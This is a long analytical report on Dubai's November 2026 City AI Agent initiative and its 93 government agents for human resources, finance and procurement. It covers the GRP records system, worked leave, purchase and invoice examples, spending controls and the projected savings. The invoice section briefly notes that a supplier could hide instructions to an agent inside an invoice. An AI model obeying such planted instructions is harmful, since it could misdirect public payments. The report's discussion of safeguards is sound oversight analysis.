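# Dubai's City AI Agent and its 93 AI agents for government administration

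## What Dubai announced in November 2026

Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Crown Prince of Dubai, approved the City AI Agent on 18 November 2026 at the AI Retreat, a government meeting on artificial intelligence. The planned system would work out what a resident needs from the government and complete the procedures across departments. He also launched 93 AI agents for the government's internal work in human resources, finance and procurement. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using other computer systems, instead of only answering questions.

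The retreat took place on the first day of Dubai Future Week, a four-day series of events that the government's Dubai Future Foundation organised at Emirates Towers and the Museum of the Future. The 2025 retreat was part of Dubai AI Week, whose organisers described it as a closed-door gathering of more than 100 decision-makers and AI leaders. If the 2026 retreat was also closed, the public knows only what the government chose to release about it. On the same day, Sheikh Hamdan watched an AI contest with a prize of one million dirhams and opened a fundraising campaign for cancer patients, and both later shared headlines with the 93 agents.

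### The four systems

The fullest account from a source close to the government is a report by WAM, the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Al Bayan published as *حمدان بن محمد يعتمد مبادرة "وكيل المدينة الذكي"* ("Hamdan bin Mohammed approves the 'City AI Agent' initiative") (2026). The report covers four systems, and WAM chose its verbs carefully, so they are a fair guide to how far each system had come.

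| System | What Sheikh Hamdan did | Purpose | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| City AI Agent | Approved the initiative | Understand residents' needs and complete procedures across government entities | Residents |
| Government Resources AI Agents | Launched | Human resources, finance and procurement work, by 93 agents | Government entities |
| NxtBI | Launched | Analyse government data in response to questions in ordinary language | Officials |
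| Dubai Nexus | Reviewed | Support the development of the City AI Agent; no further description | Not published |

"Government entity" is the local term for a department, authority or other public body. The 93 agents operate in Government Resource Planning (GRP), the shared software in which these entities keep their staff, financial and purchasing records. Digital Dubai, the government body responsible for shared digital systems and data, showed its NxtBI platform in December at the technology fair GITEX. According to Al Bayan's report on Digital Dubai's exhibits, *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن مرحلة جديدة من العمل الحكومي خلال «جيتكس»* (2026), an official types a question and the platform picks the data, analyses it and builds a forecast or a dashboard, but a human makes the decision.

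Little is known about Dubai Nexus. WAM described it only as one of the "enablers" of the next phase of government work, along with the 93 agents and NxtBI. The name suggests that it connects systems, which an agent working across departments would need, but this is a guess.

Sheikh Hamdan approved an initiative, which is a decision to pursue something rather than acceptance of a finished product. In WAM's Arabic text, the other three systems support "the move towards developing" the City AI Agent, so most of the development presumably lay ahead. A few days later, iFynx, a software company with customers in the UAE, reviewed the announcement to see what its clients could plan around. Its blog post, *Dubai City AI Agent Approved* (2026), lists three gaps: no launch date, no first services and no access for outside developers. iFynx is selling its own services and is no authority on Dubai's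 plans, but its list agrees with the news reports, which also give no supplier, AI model or budget for the City AI Agent.

A missing launch date is normal for a project at this stage. The missing list of first services matters more because it makes the risk harder to judge. An agent that renews parking permits and one that handles business licences can do very different amounts of damage. Until Dubai names the model and the supplier, outsiders cannot look up the model's test results or find out which company would process residents' data.

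### Who decides and who builds

Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the UAE. It has its own ruler and government alongside the federal government, and the same people often hold posts in both. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is Ruler of Dubai and Vice President and Prime Minister of the UAE. His son Sheikh Hamdan is Crown Prince of Dubai and federal Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Defence.

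Sheikh Hamdan's Dubai posts are the ones that matter for the City AI Agent. He chairs the Executive Council of Dubai, the emirate's equivalent of a cabinet, and a committee on future technology and the digital economy, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs meeting of the Higher Committee*. He also chairs the board of trustees of the Dubai Future Foundation, which hosted the event. His approval matters because the system has to reach into dozens of departments, and he can tell them to cooperate. However, the reports mention no review of the plan by anyone outside the bodies he chairs.

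The City AI Agent is separate from the federal government's programme, which has its own agents and aims to move half of government operations and services to AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* describes the framework for agents in federal ministries that the Cabinet, which Sheikh Mohammed chairs, approved.

Nobody has said outright who will build the City AI Agent, but Digital Dubai is the most likely builder. Its director general, Hamad Obaid Al Mansoori, spoke for the initiative on the day it was announced. Digital Dubai also presents DubaiAI, the city's existing digital assistant, which residents reach through the DubaiNow app and the Dubai.ae website. The Dubai Future Foundation's role seems to be finding uses for AI agents. In October it started a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 government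 entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Some of these could become early services of the City AI Agent, though no official has publicly linked the two.

### What officials mean by an agent

Suppose a resident's permit expires next month. If she asks a chatbot how to renew it, the chatbot replies with a list of documents, the fee and a link to the right form, and she has to do the rest herself. An agent would renew the permit for her. It would sign in on her behalf, find the old permit, check that her documents are still valid, fill in the application, pay the fee, submit the form and tell her when the new permit is ready. Both might use the same language model, but the agent also has access to other computer systems and can choose each step based on the result of the last one. The resident may notice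 a chatbot's bad advice before acting on it, whereas an agent that makes a mistake may already have sent an application or a payment.

Al Mansoori made much the same distinction in December. He told visitors to GITEX that AI would no longer only help people but would also complete tasks on their behalf "within clear powers", according to Al Bayan. Digital Dubai gave the example of a new version of DubaiAI that completes services as well as answering questions about them.

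"Agentic AI" is AI that works through agents, and official descriptions of it vary in how large a role they leave for humans. When Sheikh Hamdan announced a plan for private companies in May, the Dubai Media Office defined the term as "self-executing and self-leading artificial intelligence". *Dubai brings 50-plus entities together at GITEX 2026 to showcase AI vision*, an article by Menon in the Dubai daily Gulf News, describes it more mildly, as technology that carries out tasks and coordinates processes "with limited human intervention". Al Mansoori's phrase "clear powers" is the most useful of the three for residents because it implies a list of what the agent may and may not do. Officials published no such list when they announced the City AI Agent.

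The official Arabic term for agentic AI literally means "assisting AI", although Al Mansoori's point is that the software does more than assist. The City AI Agent's Arabic name fits better because it uses *wakil*, an ordinary word for someone who acts on another person's behalf.

### "AI-native government"

Officials presented the City AI Agent as a step towards an "AI-native government", a phrase that WAM printed in English next to an Arabic version meaning roughly "a government designed to work with AI". Explaining the idea, Sheikh Hamdan said he wants Dubai to move from improving existing services with AI to redesigning the way its government operates around what AI can do.

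At GITEX, Digital Dubai added prediction to its stated aims. Menon reports that it wants the government to work out people's needs in advance instead of waiting for them to apply, and wants procedures to become less visible in daily life. A department that puts its permit renewal form online and adds a chatbot is using AI, but an AI-native department, on this account, would start from the expiry date already in its records and question why the resident has to apply.

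The underlying idea is sensible. Many government procedures exist because one office cannot see another's information, and software with access to both would make some of them unnecessary. But these statements include no measure that an outsider could use in 2028 to check whether Dubai had become AI-native or had simply added agents to the old procedures. Prediction also requires somebody to combine residents' records and keep monitoring them. Menon's article makes a general commitment to trust and responsible use of technology, but gives no detail on how this would be handled.

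### The Arabic text, the English reports and the headlines

The Arabic and English versions describe the projected savings differently. The WAM text presents the figures as targets, using the Arabic phrase *min al-mustahdaf* ("the target is that"). The target is for the 93 agents to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year, saving more than 812,000 working hours and cutting costs by more than 151 million dirhams (about $41 million) across 85 government entities. In the main English report, published in Gulf News the same evening, Saseendran writes that the agents "are expected to" achieve these results (*Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*).

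The English version makes the stronger claim because it presents the figures as an expectation, which a reader may fairly assume somebody has worked out. The Arabic presents them as a target, which an organisation can set without evidence that it is achievable. Neither version reports measured results. The Arabic also applies "annually" only to the tasks. The hours and dirhams are probably yearly figures too, but the wording is unclear.

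The reporter probably did not change "target" to "expected". "Expected" also appears in TAG 91.1's *Dubai's 'City AI Agent' initiative to transform government operations*, a radio station's report from later that night, which shares an entire sentence with the Gulf News article. Among the Arabic reports, the opening of the WAM text likewise appears almost word for word in Emarat Al Youm's *حمدان بن محمد يعتمد «وكيل المدينة الذكي»* (2026). Most likely, the government issued its statement in both languages and the two versions did not quite match. If so, the Arabic is safer to rely on because it claims less.

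Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent and launched the 93 agents, as the body of Saseendran's article correctly reports. But the article's headline says that Dubai launched the City AI Agent, and the line below it says that Sheikh Hamdan approved the 93 agents "to free up 812,000 working hours and save Dh151m". Someone who read only those two lines would conclude that the City AI Agent was already running and would save the government 812,000 hours. Both savings figures are for the 93 internal agents, and nobody has published one for the City AI Agent.

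Other newsrooms avoided this mistake by leaving the 93 agents out of their headlines. Emirates 24|7's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves City AI Agent initiative at Dubai Future Week* (2026) does not mention them at the top. Al Ittihad's *حمدان بن محمد يعتمد مبادرة «وكيل المدينة الذكي»* (2026) pairs the City AI Agent with the AI contest, as WAM did, and Emarat Al Youm paired it with the cancer campaign. They were following the government's lead. The Dubai Media Office's post on X that day, which TAG 91.1 reproduced, lists the City AI Agent, the contest and the campaign, but not the 93 agents, the larger of the two AI systems that Sheikh Hamdan actually launched.

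## The 93 agents for human resources, finance and procurement

The 93 agents work inside GRP, which dates from 2003. GRP already holds most of the data an agent would need for office work, such as each employee's remaining leave, the orders a department has placed and the invoices it has paid. The government has published far more about GRP than about the agents, so GRP is the best available guide to what they could do.

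### GRP and its records

Companies call this kind of software enterprise resource planning. It links programs for staff, money and purchasing so that they all use the same records. When a storekeeper records a delivery, the accounts office can see it at once without anyone sending a form. GRP had more than 40 such programs and apps by 2021, when the Dubai Chamber of Commerce and Industry joined, according to Gulf Today (2021).

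The staff records are the best documented. Digital Dubai's *Human Resources Management System* describes a single store of personal and job information on regular and outsourced employees, from hiring to retirement. Digital Dubai gave more detail in its entry for a 2025 technology prize, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, published as *The Government Resource Planning (GRP) Human Resource Management System (HRMS)*. The system handles recruitment, payroll and performance reviews, and more than 250 kinds of staff request are now digital. GRP also holds attendance records, as Dubai Media Office's *DHA launches GRP Attendance Management System* describes.

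GRP members share a list of suppliers for purchasing. When Dubai Customs joined in 2021, it gained access to that list and to automated purchase orders, the Dubai Media Office reported. Customs could also import approved price offers from Tejari, an online bidding platform, and turn them into orders.

In 2012, 42 entities used GRP, according to Al Bawaba's *Dubai eGovernment updates Government Resources Planning systems*. The number rose to about 70 in 2021 and more than 85, double the 2012 figure, by the time of the prize entry. Most of the large departments evidently joined early, since GRP already covered more than 90% of Dubai government employees and 95% of budgets in 2016, according to U4SSC's *Enhancing innovation and participation in smart sustainable cities*, a UN publication.

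All these numbers come from the government, and they are not always consistent. In January 2021 the Dubai Media Office said GRP covered "more than 45,000 resources". Seven months later Gulf Today reported more than 73,000 employees, though the two figures may count different things. Digital Dubai told the World Bank in its *GovTech SNG GTMI Survey* (2022) that it releases data on GRP's use and benefits through "a coordinated marketing and communication effort", which is a reason to treat any single figure with some caution.

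The software comes from the American company Oracle. In 2012 the government hired the Indian IT firm Mahindra Satyam to move its seven main systems, including payroll, finance and purchasing, to a newer Oracle version. According to Digital Dubai's prize entry, the staff system is based on Oracle E-Business Suite R12.2.10.

In April 2026 Sheikh Hamdan reviewed a second generation of GRP, a joint project of Digital Dubai, the Department of Finance and the Dubai Government Human Resources Department. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities* lists upgraded systems for finance, staff, payroll, procurement, contracts, property and maintenance, but does not name a supplier. The launch reports do not mention which generation the 93 agents use. The new system may change forms and data fields, and any agent that depends on them would need updating to remain reliable.

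### Why one agent can serve many entities

In GRP, an agent finds the same kinds of record at every entity, so developers can build it once. Differences between entities, such as who approves a purchase and up to what amount, can go into settings. If each of the 85 entities kept its records in its own software, developers would have to connect an invoice-checking agent to 85 systems, each with its own names for an order number or a delivery date. In the worst case, 93 agents would need 93 × 85 = 7,905 connections, and somebody would have to repair them whenever a department updated its software.

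According to Digital Dubai's prize entry, GRP offers many application programming interfaces, which are fixed ways for one program to request data from another or send data to it. An agent can use them instead of clicking through screens as an employee would.

A separate ITU report on digital financial services found that Dubai's earlier shared electronic systems had cut the time to introduce a new service by 30–40%, compared with each entity building its own. Those were conventional systems, so the figure shouldn't be applied to AI agents, though the reason for the saving is the same.

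Not every entity that shares GRP uses all of it. When the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Foundation joined in 2013, it took five parts (finance, payables, payroll, purchasing and human resources), which a Department of Finance support centre helped to run, WAM (2013) reported. According to Digital Dubai, an entity must already be using five Oracle programs to get GRP's asset maintenance service. An agent for purchase requests can help only entities that keep their purchasing in GRP, so some of the 85 entities may get fewer than 93 agents.

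The shared design carries two risks that separate systems would limit. A faulty update to one agent could cause the same mistake in dozens of departments at once. An agent that serves both Dubai Police and Dubai Municipality, two of the partners in the staff system, could also let officials in one read the other's staff records. GRP presumably separates those records for human users already, and the agents would need the same barriers, with access that depends on which entity they are serving at the time.

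Digital Dubai's white paper, summarised in Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*, urges entities to move from standalone AI initiatives to one connected system. But three days after the launch of the 93 agents, Emarat Al Youm reported that the Mohammed bin Rashid Housing Establishment had introduced its own digital agents to work alongside employees on operational and administrative tasks. These may suit housing work better than shared agents, but if other entities also introduce their own, Dubai will pay for some of the same work several times.

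### What the government has published about the agents

The government has published almost nothing about the agents beyond their number, their three fields and their place in GRP. WAM called them specialised, and the only other details officials gave were the targets for tasks, hours and costs.

They did not name any of the agents or say how many work in each field. They also left out the agents' tasks, the AI model, the supplier, and which actions need an official's approval. Digital Dubai could have filled these gaps at GITEX in December, but Al Bayan's account of its exhibits covers about ten systems and does not mention the 93 agents.

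An outsider can learn little from the number 93 without a definition of "agent". One developer might build a single agent for leave requests, while another might split the same work among three agents that check the balance, draft the request and notify the manager.

Digital Dubai and the Dubai Government Human Resources Department held a workshop in October for human resources directors and specialists from government entities, which gives the closest available view of the preparations. Al Bayan reported on 29 October that participants reviewed existing uses of AI, looked for new ones, chose priorities and discussed practical steps towards a roadmap. Khalifa Al Marri, who runs shared government services at Digital Dubai's government establishment, said entities had to move on from exploring opportunities to defining practical uses that could grow. Eman Saleh bin Khatem of the human resources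 department wanted AI to shorten procedures and make practice more consistent between entities, and wanted matching investment in employees' skills.

The timing is odd if directors were still choosing priorities at the end of October, 20 days before the launch. In that case, the human resources agents among the 93 either came from uses already running or were not all finished. The first seems more likely because the workshop reviewed existing uses, but the word "launched" does not prove that all 93 were operating in all 85 entities.

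Officials have at least endorsed human control in general terms. According to Gulf News' *DGHR forum explores how Agentic AI is transforming jobs, public-sector decision-making* (2026), the human resources department held a forum in June with the theme "Agents at Work. Humans in Charge. Policy as Guide." The theme doesn't specify how much control officials have over a particular agent. An official might approve each action in advance, look only at unusual cases or read a monthly summary.

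Dubai could answer most of these questions by publishing one line per agent, listing the records it can read, the records it can change, the largest sum it can commit and who approves anything larger. It might reasonably keep the exact sums private, since a dishonest supplier could use them to stay just under a limit, but the other three items would reveal little that could be misused.

### A leave request

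The following examples use ordinary office practice and invented details to show what an agent in each field could do. They do not describe documented Dubai procedures.

An employee writes, "I'd like the first week of March off for my sister's wedding." The agent turns this into a type of leave and two dates. It then reads her staff record, which shows 12 days of annual leave remaining, and the calendar, which shows five working days in that week. It checks whether too many of her colleagues will be away and drafts a request in GRP. After her manager approves it, the agent reduces her balance to seven days, marks the week in the attendance system so that she does not appear absent without permission, and sends her a confirmation.

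Only the first step needs a language model, and a form with a menu and two date boxes would remove that need. The remaining steps are subtraction and comparison, which fixed rules do faster and more predictably. A model is more useful for messier requests. An employee whose father has gone into hospital may not know which of several kinds of leave applies, and may attach a doctor's letter in another language. A model can read the letter, find the relevant rules and suggest the options. The employee should still choose, because she could lose pay if she takes the wrong type of leave.

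### A purchase request

A manager asks for 100 chairs for a new waiting room by September. The agent turns the message into a structured request with an item, a quantity, a date and a budget code. It checks the stock records for spare chairs, the contracts for an existing furniture supplier and the accounts for the money. In this example, the budget has 50,000 dirhams left and the entity has to invite offers.

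Two suppliers reply. One charges Dh380 a chair and mentions a Dh3,000 delivery fee in a note at the end, so its total is Dh41,000. The other charges Dh400 a chair with delivery included, for a total of Dh40,000. A rule that picks the lowest unit price would choose the more expensive offer. A language model can find the fee in the note and put both offers into the same table, and ordinary software can then calculate each total. A buyer chooses the second supplier and an authorised manager approves the order. The agent issues the order and reserves Dh40,000, which leaves Dh10,000 in the budget.

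By 2021, before Dubai had AI agents, Tejari could automatically turn an approved offer into a purchase order. The likely gains from AI are earlier in the process, where people write vague requests and suppliers answer in different formats. The federal government also gave one of its first agents procurement work, according to MITSMR Middle East's *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support*.

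Faster purchasing can still be wasteful. According to a use case on Dubai's dub.ai website, governments worldwide spend about $13 trillion a year on public contracts, and an estimated quarter of it is wasted, partly because buyers take too narrow a view. An agent can correctly process an order for 100 waiting-room chairs that nobody needs. To prevent this, it would have to check whether the waiting room needs them or whether another department is about to give some away.

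### An invoice

Only 95 of the 100 chairs arrive. A storekeeper counts them and records the number in GRP, but the supplier bills for the full order. Accountants deal with this by comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check they call three-way matching. Leaving out tax, an agent would go through these steps:

| Step | What the agent reads | Result | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
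| Read the invoice | Supplier's document | 100 chairs at Dh400, total Dh40,000 | Language model if layouts vary |
| Find the order | Purchase order in GRP | 100 chairs at Dh400 | Fixed rule if the invoice gives the order number |
| Find the delivery | Storekeeper's record | 95 chairs | Fixed rule |
| Work out the amount due | Order price and delivery count | 95 × Dh400 = Dh38,000 | Arithmetic |
| Compare the amounts | Invoice total and amount due | Dh40,000 − Dh38,000 = Dh2,000 to hold back | Arithmetic |
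| Tell the supplier | Results of the earlier steps | Message about the five missing chairs | Template or language model |

The agent records the Dh2,000 hold in GRP and sends the remaining Dh38,000 for approval. Some offices would block the whole invoice until the supplier corrected it, which is simpler but makes the supplier wait for money it has earned.

Business software, Oracle's included, could do the matching long before language models existed. A model helps when the documents describe the same goods differently. The invoice might list "20 packs, visitor seating, grey" where the order has "100 chairs". A rule comparing the two quantities would report a shortage of 80. A model could work out from the product description that each pack holds five chairs, so the supplier has billed for 100. It should then pass the numbers to ordinary software for the calculation. If the model misread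 the delivery count as 96, the government would pay Dh400 for a chair it never received. Agents make subtler mistakes too, and a supplier could hide instructions to the agent in the invoice.

The rule for small differences also needs care. Many offices let minor mismatches through because investigating them costs more than they are worth. Here the shortfall is 5% of the order, so if the office tolerates differences of up to 5%, the agent will follow its rules and still pay for all 100 chairs. Adding a fixed limit below Dh2,000 alongside the percentage would catch the error.

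The case stays open after the payment. If the five chairs arrive in October, the storekeeper updates the count and the agent releases the money. If they never arrive, the supplier should issue a credit note, a document that cancels part of the bill. If the supplier sends a new invoice for the last five chairs, the agent has to detect that the first invoice already covers them, or the government could pay the Dh2,000 twice.

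### Controls on spending and payment

Finance offices' usual safeguards against error and fraud long predate AI, but they suit agents with some changes. The oldest is to have different people order goods, confirm delivery and approve payment. Someone who did all three could order chairs from a friend, record a delivery that never happened and pay the bill.

For agents, this means separate accounts with separate permissions. Three agents that sign in through one powerful account are no safer than a single agent. Even with separate accounts, two agents built on the same model may misread a document in the same way. In the chair example, the storekeeper's count is the most valuable check because the storekeeper looked at the chairs.

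Spending limits need similar changes. Suppose a manager may approve orders up to Dh25,000. The Dh40,000 order has to go to someone more senior, but the manager could approve two Dh20,000 orders for 50 chairs each, so the software has to add related orders together. Agents also need a daily or weekly limit on their total payments. An agent that overpaid 1,000 invoices by Dh200 each would lose Dh200,000 without making any payment that looked unusual. GRP should enforce these limits because it can refuse a payment, whereas a model may fail to follow a written instruction.

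Human approval also protects less than it seems to, because an official who has to approve 500 matching invoices a day will soon stop reading them. It would be better to let exact matches below a modest sum go through and check a random sample afterwards, so that officials have time for cases like the missing chairs. When that case reaches an official, they should get the order, the delivery count and the invoice together, with the Dh2,000 difference marked.

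Every action also needs an entry in a log that the agent cannot edit. For the chairs, the entry would list the agent and its version, the time, the three document numbers, the rule behind the hold and the name of the official who approved the payment. It should also record what each field contained before the agent changed it. Adding the model's explanation of its choice is useful, but it is a poor substitute for these details because it may not match what the software did.

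Officials can use those earlier values to undo a mistake, though some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. An official can restore five days of leave in a minute. An order is easy to cancel until the supplier ships the goods. Once a payment has left the bank, the office has to ask for the money back or deduct it from a later bill, so the strictest check should come just before payment. Because 85 entities share the system, Digital Dubai would also need a way to stop one agent everywhere at once and list every record it had changed since a faulty update.

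Dubai has some of the tools for this. The projects that Sheikh Hamdan reviewed in April included closed test environments, where entities can try out AI before using it on live records. The Department of Finance is also gradually introducing Eltizam, an AI system that checks whether entities follow financial rules. The department told Emarat Al Youm in August that Eltizam produces a compliance report in under a minute and recommends corrections. If Eltizam also examines the agents' transactions, a department other than Digital Dubai will be checking their work, although the Department of Finance is a partner in the new GRP and someone would still have to act on Eltizam's recommendations.

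## What the projected savings amount to

The government's targets for the 93 agents are more than 34 million tasks a year, more than 812,000 working hours saved and more than Dh151 million (about $41 million) in lower costs across 85 entities. Neither the WAM text in Al Bayan nor the English article by Saseendran explains how officials reached these figures, how much time and money the same work took before the agents, or what the agents cost to run. Outsiders therefore cannot check the totals, but they can divide them by one another and judge whether the ratios are plausible.

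### The targets per task, agent and entity

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 812,000 hours ÷ 34 million tasks | About 86 seconds saved per task |
| Dh151 million ÷ 812,000 hours | About Dh186 ($51) per hour saved |
| Dh151 million ÷ 34 million tasks | About Dh4.44 per task |
| 34 million tasks ÷ 93 agents | About 366,000 tasks per agent |
| 812,000 hours ÷ 85 entities | About 9,550 hours per entity |
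| Dh151 million ÷ 85 entities | About Dh1.8 million per entity |
| 812,000 hours ÷ 1,800 hours a year | About 450 full-time jobs |

The last row is based on a full-time employee working 225 eight-hour days a year. The table also presents the hours and dirhams as yearly figures, but the Arabic text is unclear on this. If they were totals for three years, the saving would fall to about 29 seconds per task and 150 jobs.

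Eighty-six seconds is a small saving for a whole invoice but a reasonable one for a single step. The invoice for the chairs took six steps, so the office saves about eight and a half minutes on it if the agents' software counts each step as a task, but less than a minute and a half if it counts the whole invoice as one. The number of tasks suggests that the software counts steps. GRP covered more than 73,000 employees in 2021, so 34 million tasks would be about 466 per employee per year, or two every working day. Few employees generate two leave requests, purchases or invoices a day, but the software could easily perform two small checks per employee.

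Some of those checks may be work that nobody did before. Suppose accountants used to check one invoice in ten for duplicate billing, and an agent now checks them all. The extra checks may catch overpayments, but if officials count the time a person would have needed for every check as time saved, nine-tenths of those hours are hours that nobody worked. A baseline would show whether this happened.

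The targets also depend on how many entities use the agents. Two days after the launch, Digital Dubai reported more than 90 AI applications running in 20 government entities, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). These are probably not the same as the 93 agents, because the count comes from Digital Dubai's yearly report on AI across the city. Still, the report suggests that many of the 85 entities were new to AI. If only 20 entities of average size used the 93 agents in the first year, the saving would be about 191,000 hours, less than a quarter of the target.

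### What the Dh151 million could include

At Dh186 an hour, a full-time employee would cost about Dh335,000 a year, or Dh28,000 a month. That is probably too much for a junior clerk, though it could be the full cost of a more senior employee, including allowances, pension and office space. Officials either valued each hour of staff time generously or included other savings in the Dh151 million.

If an hour of staff time costs the government Dh100, the time saved is worth about Dh81 million. The other Dh70 million would have to come from savings such as lower prices, smaller contracts with outside firms or fewer overpayments. In the chair example, the agent held back Dh2,000 for goods that never arrived, and it would take 35,000 such invoices to reach Dh70 million. This is possible across 85 entities, but only if staff had been missing such errors until now.

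Officials did not say whether they had already subtracted the cost of running the agents from the projected saving of Dh151 million. These calculations assume they had not. At an illustrative price of two US cents a task, the AI model would cost about Dh2.5 million a year for 34 million tasks. Connecting the agents to GRP, securing them, testing each update and paying people to support them would probably cost much more. At a total cost of Dh1 a task, the government would spend Dh34 million a year and keep Dh117 million of the saving. The saving would disappear at Dh4.44 a task, or Dh1.6 million a year for each agent.

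### The targets against Dubai's workforce and budget

Dubai's government does not need to transform itself to reach these targets. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai Launches ‘AI+’ to Build an AI-Ready Government Workforce* describes a plan to train 50,000 Dubai Government employees. That number is a training target, not a headcount, and the 73,000 people in GRP may include outsourced workers, but the two numbers give a rough range for the size of the workforce. A saving equivalent to 450 jobs is 0.9% of 50,000 employees or 0.6% of 73,000. Spread equally, it would be 11 to 16 hours per employee per year, or three to four minutes per working day.

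The projected savings of Dh151 million are even smaller in proportion, at about 0.15% of the roughly Dh99.5 billion in spending approved in Dubai's 2026 budget. A government could save or lose as much on the price of a single large construction project.

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, a government body that promotes AI in the public sector, has the much more ambitious goal of raising government productivity by 20%, according to Gulf News' *How Dubai is using AI to transform public services*. If this means that the same staff should do a fifth more work, 50,000 employees would have to do the work of 60,000. The 93 agents would contribute the equivalent of 450 of those 10,000 extra employees, or less than 5%. The rest would have to come from other projects, or from parts of government where staff do different work, such as inspections and policing.

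The 450 jobs could be a large share of those in human resources, finance and procurement. The government has not published how many people work in these fields. If they made up one in 20 of the people in GRP, there would be about 3,650 of them, and the agents would take over about 12% of their work. A department could absorb a change of that size over a few years, but its employees would notice it.

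### How checking reduces the gain

The 86 seconds may be a gross figure, meaning the time an employee no longer spends on the task before anyone checks what the agent did. In that case, the real saving is

net saving per task = 86 − p × c

where p is the share of tasks that a person checks and c is the number of seconds each check takes. If officials check one task in ten and spend five minutes on each, checking costs an average of 0.1 × 300 = 30 seconds per task. The saving falls to 56 seconds. It reaches zero when p is 86 ÷ 300, so with five-minute checks the agents save nothing once people check about 29% of the tasks.

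Applied to all 34 million tasks, the formula gives these yearly savings in hours:

| Share of tasks checked | One-minute checks | Two-minute checks | Five-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 784,000 | 755,000 | 670,000 |
| 10% | 755,000 | 699,000 | 529,000 |
| 20% | 699,000 | 585,000 | 245,000 |
| 30% | 642,000 | 472,000 | −38,000 |
| 100% | 245,000 | −321,000 | −2,021,000 |

If people check every task, the agents save time only when a check takes less than 86 seconds. In that time, an official can compare two numbers on a screen but cannot read a supplier's offer and look for hidden fees. Dubai would therefore struggle to save the projected 812,000 hours while having a human approve everything, unless the approvals are so quick that they provide little protection.

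Checking time counts toward c only if it is new. A manager who spent a minute approving each leave request before the agents were introduced, and still does, has lost no time. An office also loses little by keeping the payment approvals it already had.

The average check may take longer than managers expect, because the agents will pass the difficult cases to employees. Suppose an accountant used to handle 100 invoices, of which 90 took two minutes each and ten took 15 minutes each. An agent that takes over the 90 easy ones saves her three hours. The other ten still take her two and a half hours, and longer if she first has to find out what the agent did. An estimate that used her old average of 3.3 minutes for each of the 90 invoices would credit the agent with saving almost five hours.

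Correcting mistakes that slip through also takes time. If an employee needs an hour to correct a wrong payment, that cancels out the time saved on about 42 tasks. Dubai has published no error rate for the agents, so nobody outside the government can estimate the total time lost to corrections.

Officials can keep most of the gain by reserving long checks for payments and other steps that are hard to undo. If they spent five minutes on 2% of the tasks and 20 seconds on another 10%, checking would take an average of eight seconds per task, and more than 90% of the saving would remain. This works only if the 2% contains most of the expensive mistakes, so the entities need to know where the agents fail before deciding what to check.

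### When saved hours become saved money

Suppose an AI agent saves an accounts clerk half an hour a day. Her salary stays the same, so the government spends as much as before. Its spending falls only if the time saved lets it avoid another expense.

Cutting overtime and temporary staff saves money soonest. An office that pays clerks to stay late at the end of the financial year can stop once the agents take over enough of the work. Hiring fewer people takes longer to produce savings, because the office has to wait for employees to leave or for its workload to grow. Dismissing people cuts spending sooner than that, but the government may have to pay compensation, and it loses employees who understand the unusual cases.

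The clerk could also use the half hour for other work, such as chasing late deliveries or answering suppliers' questions. That would benefit the public, but it would be wrong to report the half hour as a cut in costs, because the wage bill stays the same. To claim the benefit, the government would need to show what extra work she had done.

An average entity would find it hard to turn its share of the saved time into cash. Its 9,550 hours equal about five full-time jobs, spread across three departments. If the time comes in pieces of 86 seconds from dozens of employees, no single post becomes unnecessary. If ten average entities moved their invoice and payroll work into one shared office, their combined saved time would equal about 53 jobs, and the office could easily leave some posts empty when people retired or resigned. Their shared records in GRP would make the move easier.

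The government could cut 450 jobs without dismissing anyone if it spread the cuts across the whole workforce. If 3% of the 73,000 people in GRP left each year, about 2,200 posts would become vacant, and leaving one in five of them unfilled for a year would be enough. But the vacancies would have to be in suitable jobs, since a payroll clerk cannot fill a retiring nurse's post. Among the assumed 3,650 staff in the three fields, the same 3% would produce only about 110 vacancies a year, so cutting 450 jobs there would take about four years.

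If the Dh151 million is a cut in spending, the budget should eventually show less spent on wages, overtime or contractors than would otherwise have been. If spending on those items keeps rising at the same rate, most of the Dh151 million is probably the estimated value of employees' time.

### What officials have said about jobs

Officials have presented AI as a help to employees, and when they launched the 93 agents they gave no figures for job cuts or transfers. At the October workshop on human resources, Khalifa Al Marri of Digital Dubai said the technology should let employees concentrate on tasks that add value, Al Bayan reported. Eman Saleh bin Khatem of the Dubai Government Human Resources Department wanted human resources offices to plan for the skills government will need, and she called for ways of working that balance technical capability with "human value". Neither explained what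 would happen to employees whose jobs are mostly work the agents can do.

The government has so far responded mainly with training. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence originally aimed to train 1,000 government employees in AI, and the AI+ programme has raised that target to 50,000. The federal government wants 80,000 of its staff, at every level up to minister, to learn to work with AI agents. Its plan has separate parts for leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and trainers, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026).

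Training on this scale also takes time away from work. One eight-hour day for 50,000 employees uses 400,000 hours, about half of what the 93 agents are supposed to save in a year. The training is still worthwhile if employees learn to spot the agents' mistakes, and it serves many other uses of AI. But a fair account of the first year would count a share of those hours against the savings.

A trained employee also needs a job to move to. A redeployment plan would state which posts the agents affect, where the government has vacancies, who could fill them and whether people keep their pay when they move. Outsourced workers need particular attention because they can lose their jobs when a department reduces a contract, and the government's staff numbers would not include those losses. Many foreign workers would also risk losing their right to live in the UAE, which depends on their employment.

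People outside the government have been more specific. Nikhil D'Souza, who manages the Dubai human resources company Nathan & Nathan, told The National that agents would change roles and responsibilities more than replace people. He expects employees to supervise and validate AI systems instead of doing repetitive administrative work. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told the same newspaper that within a year or two an agent would be able to do any task a person does with a keyboard and mouse.

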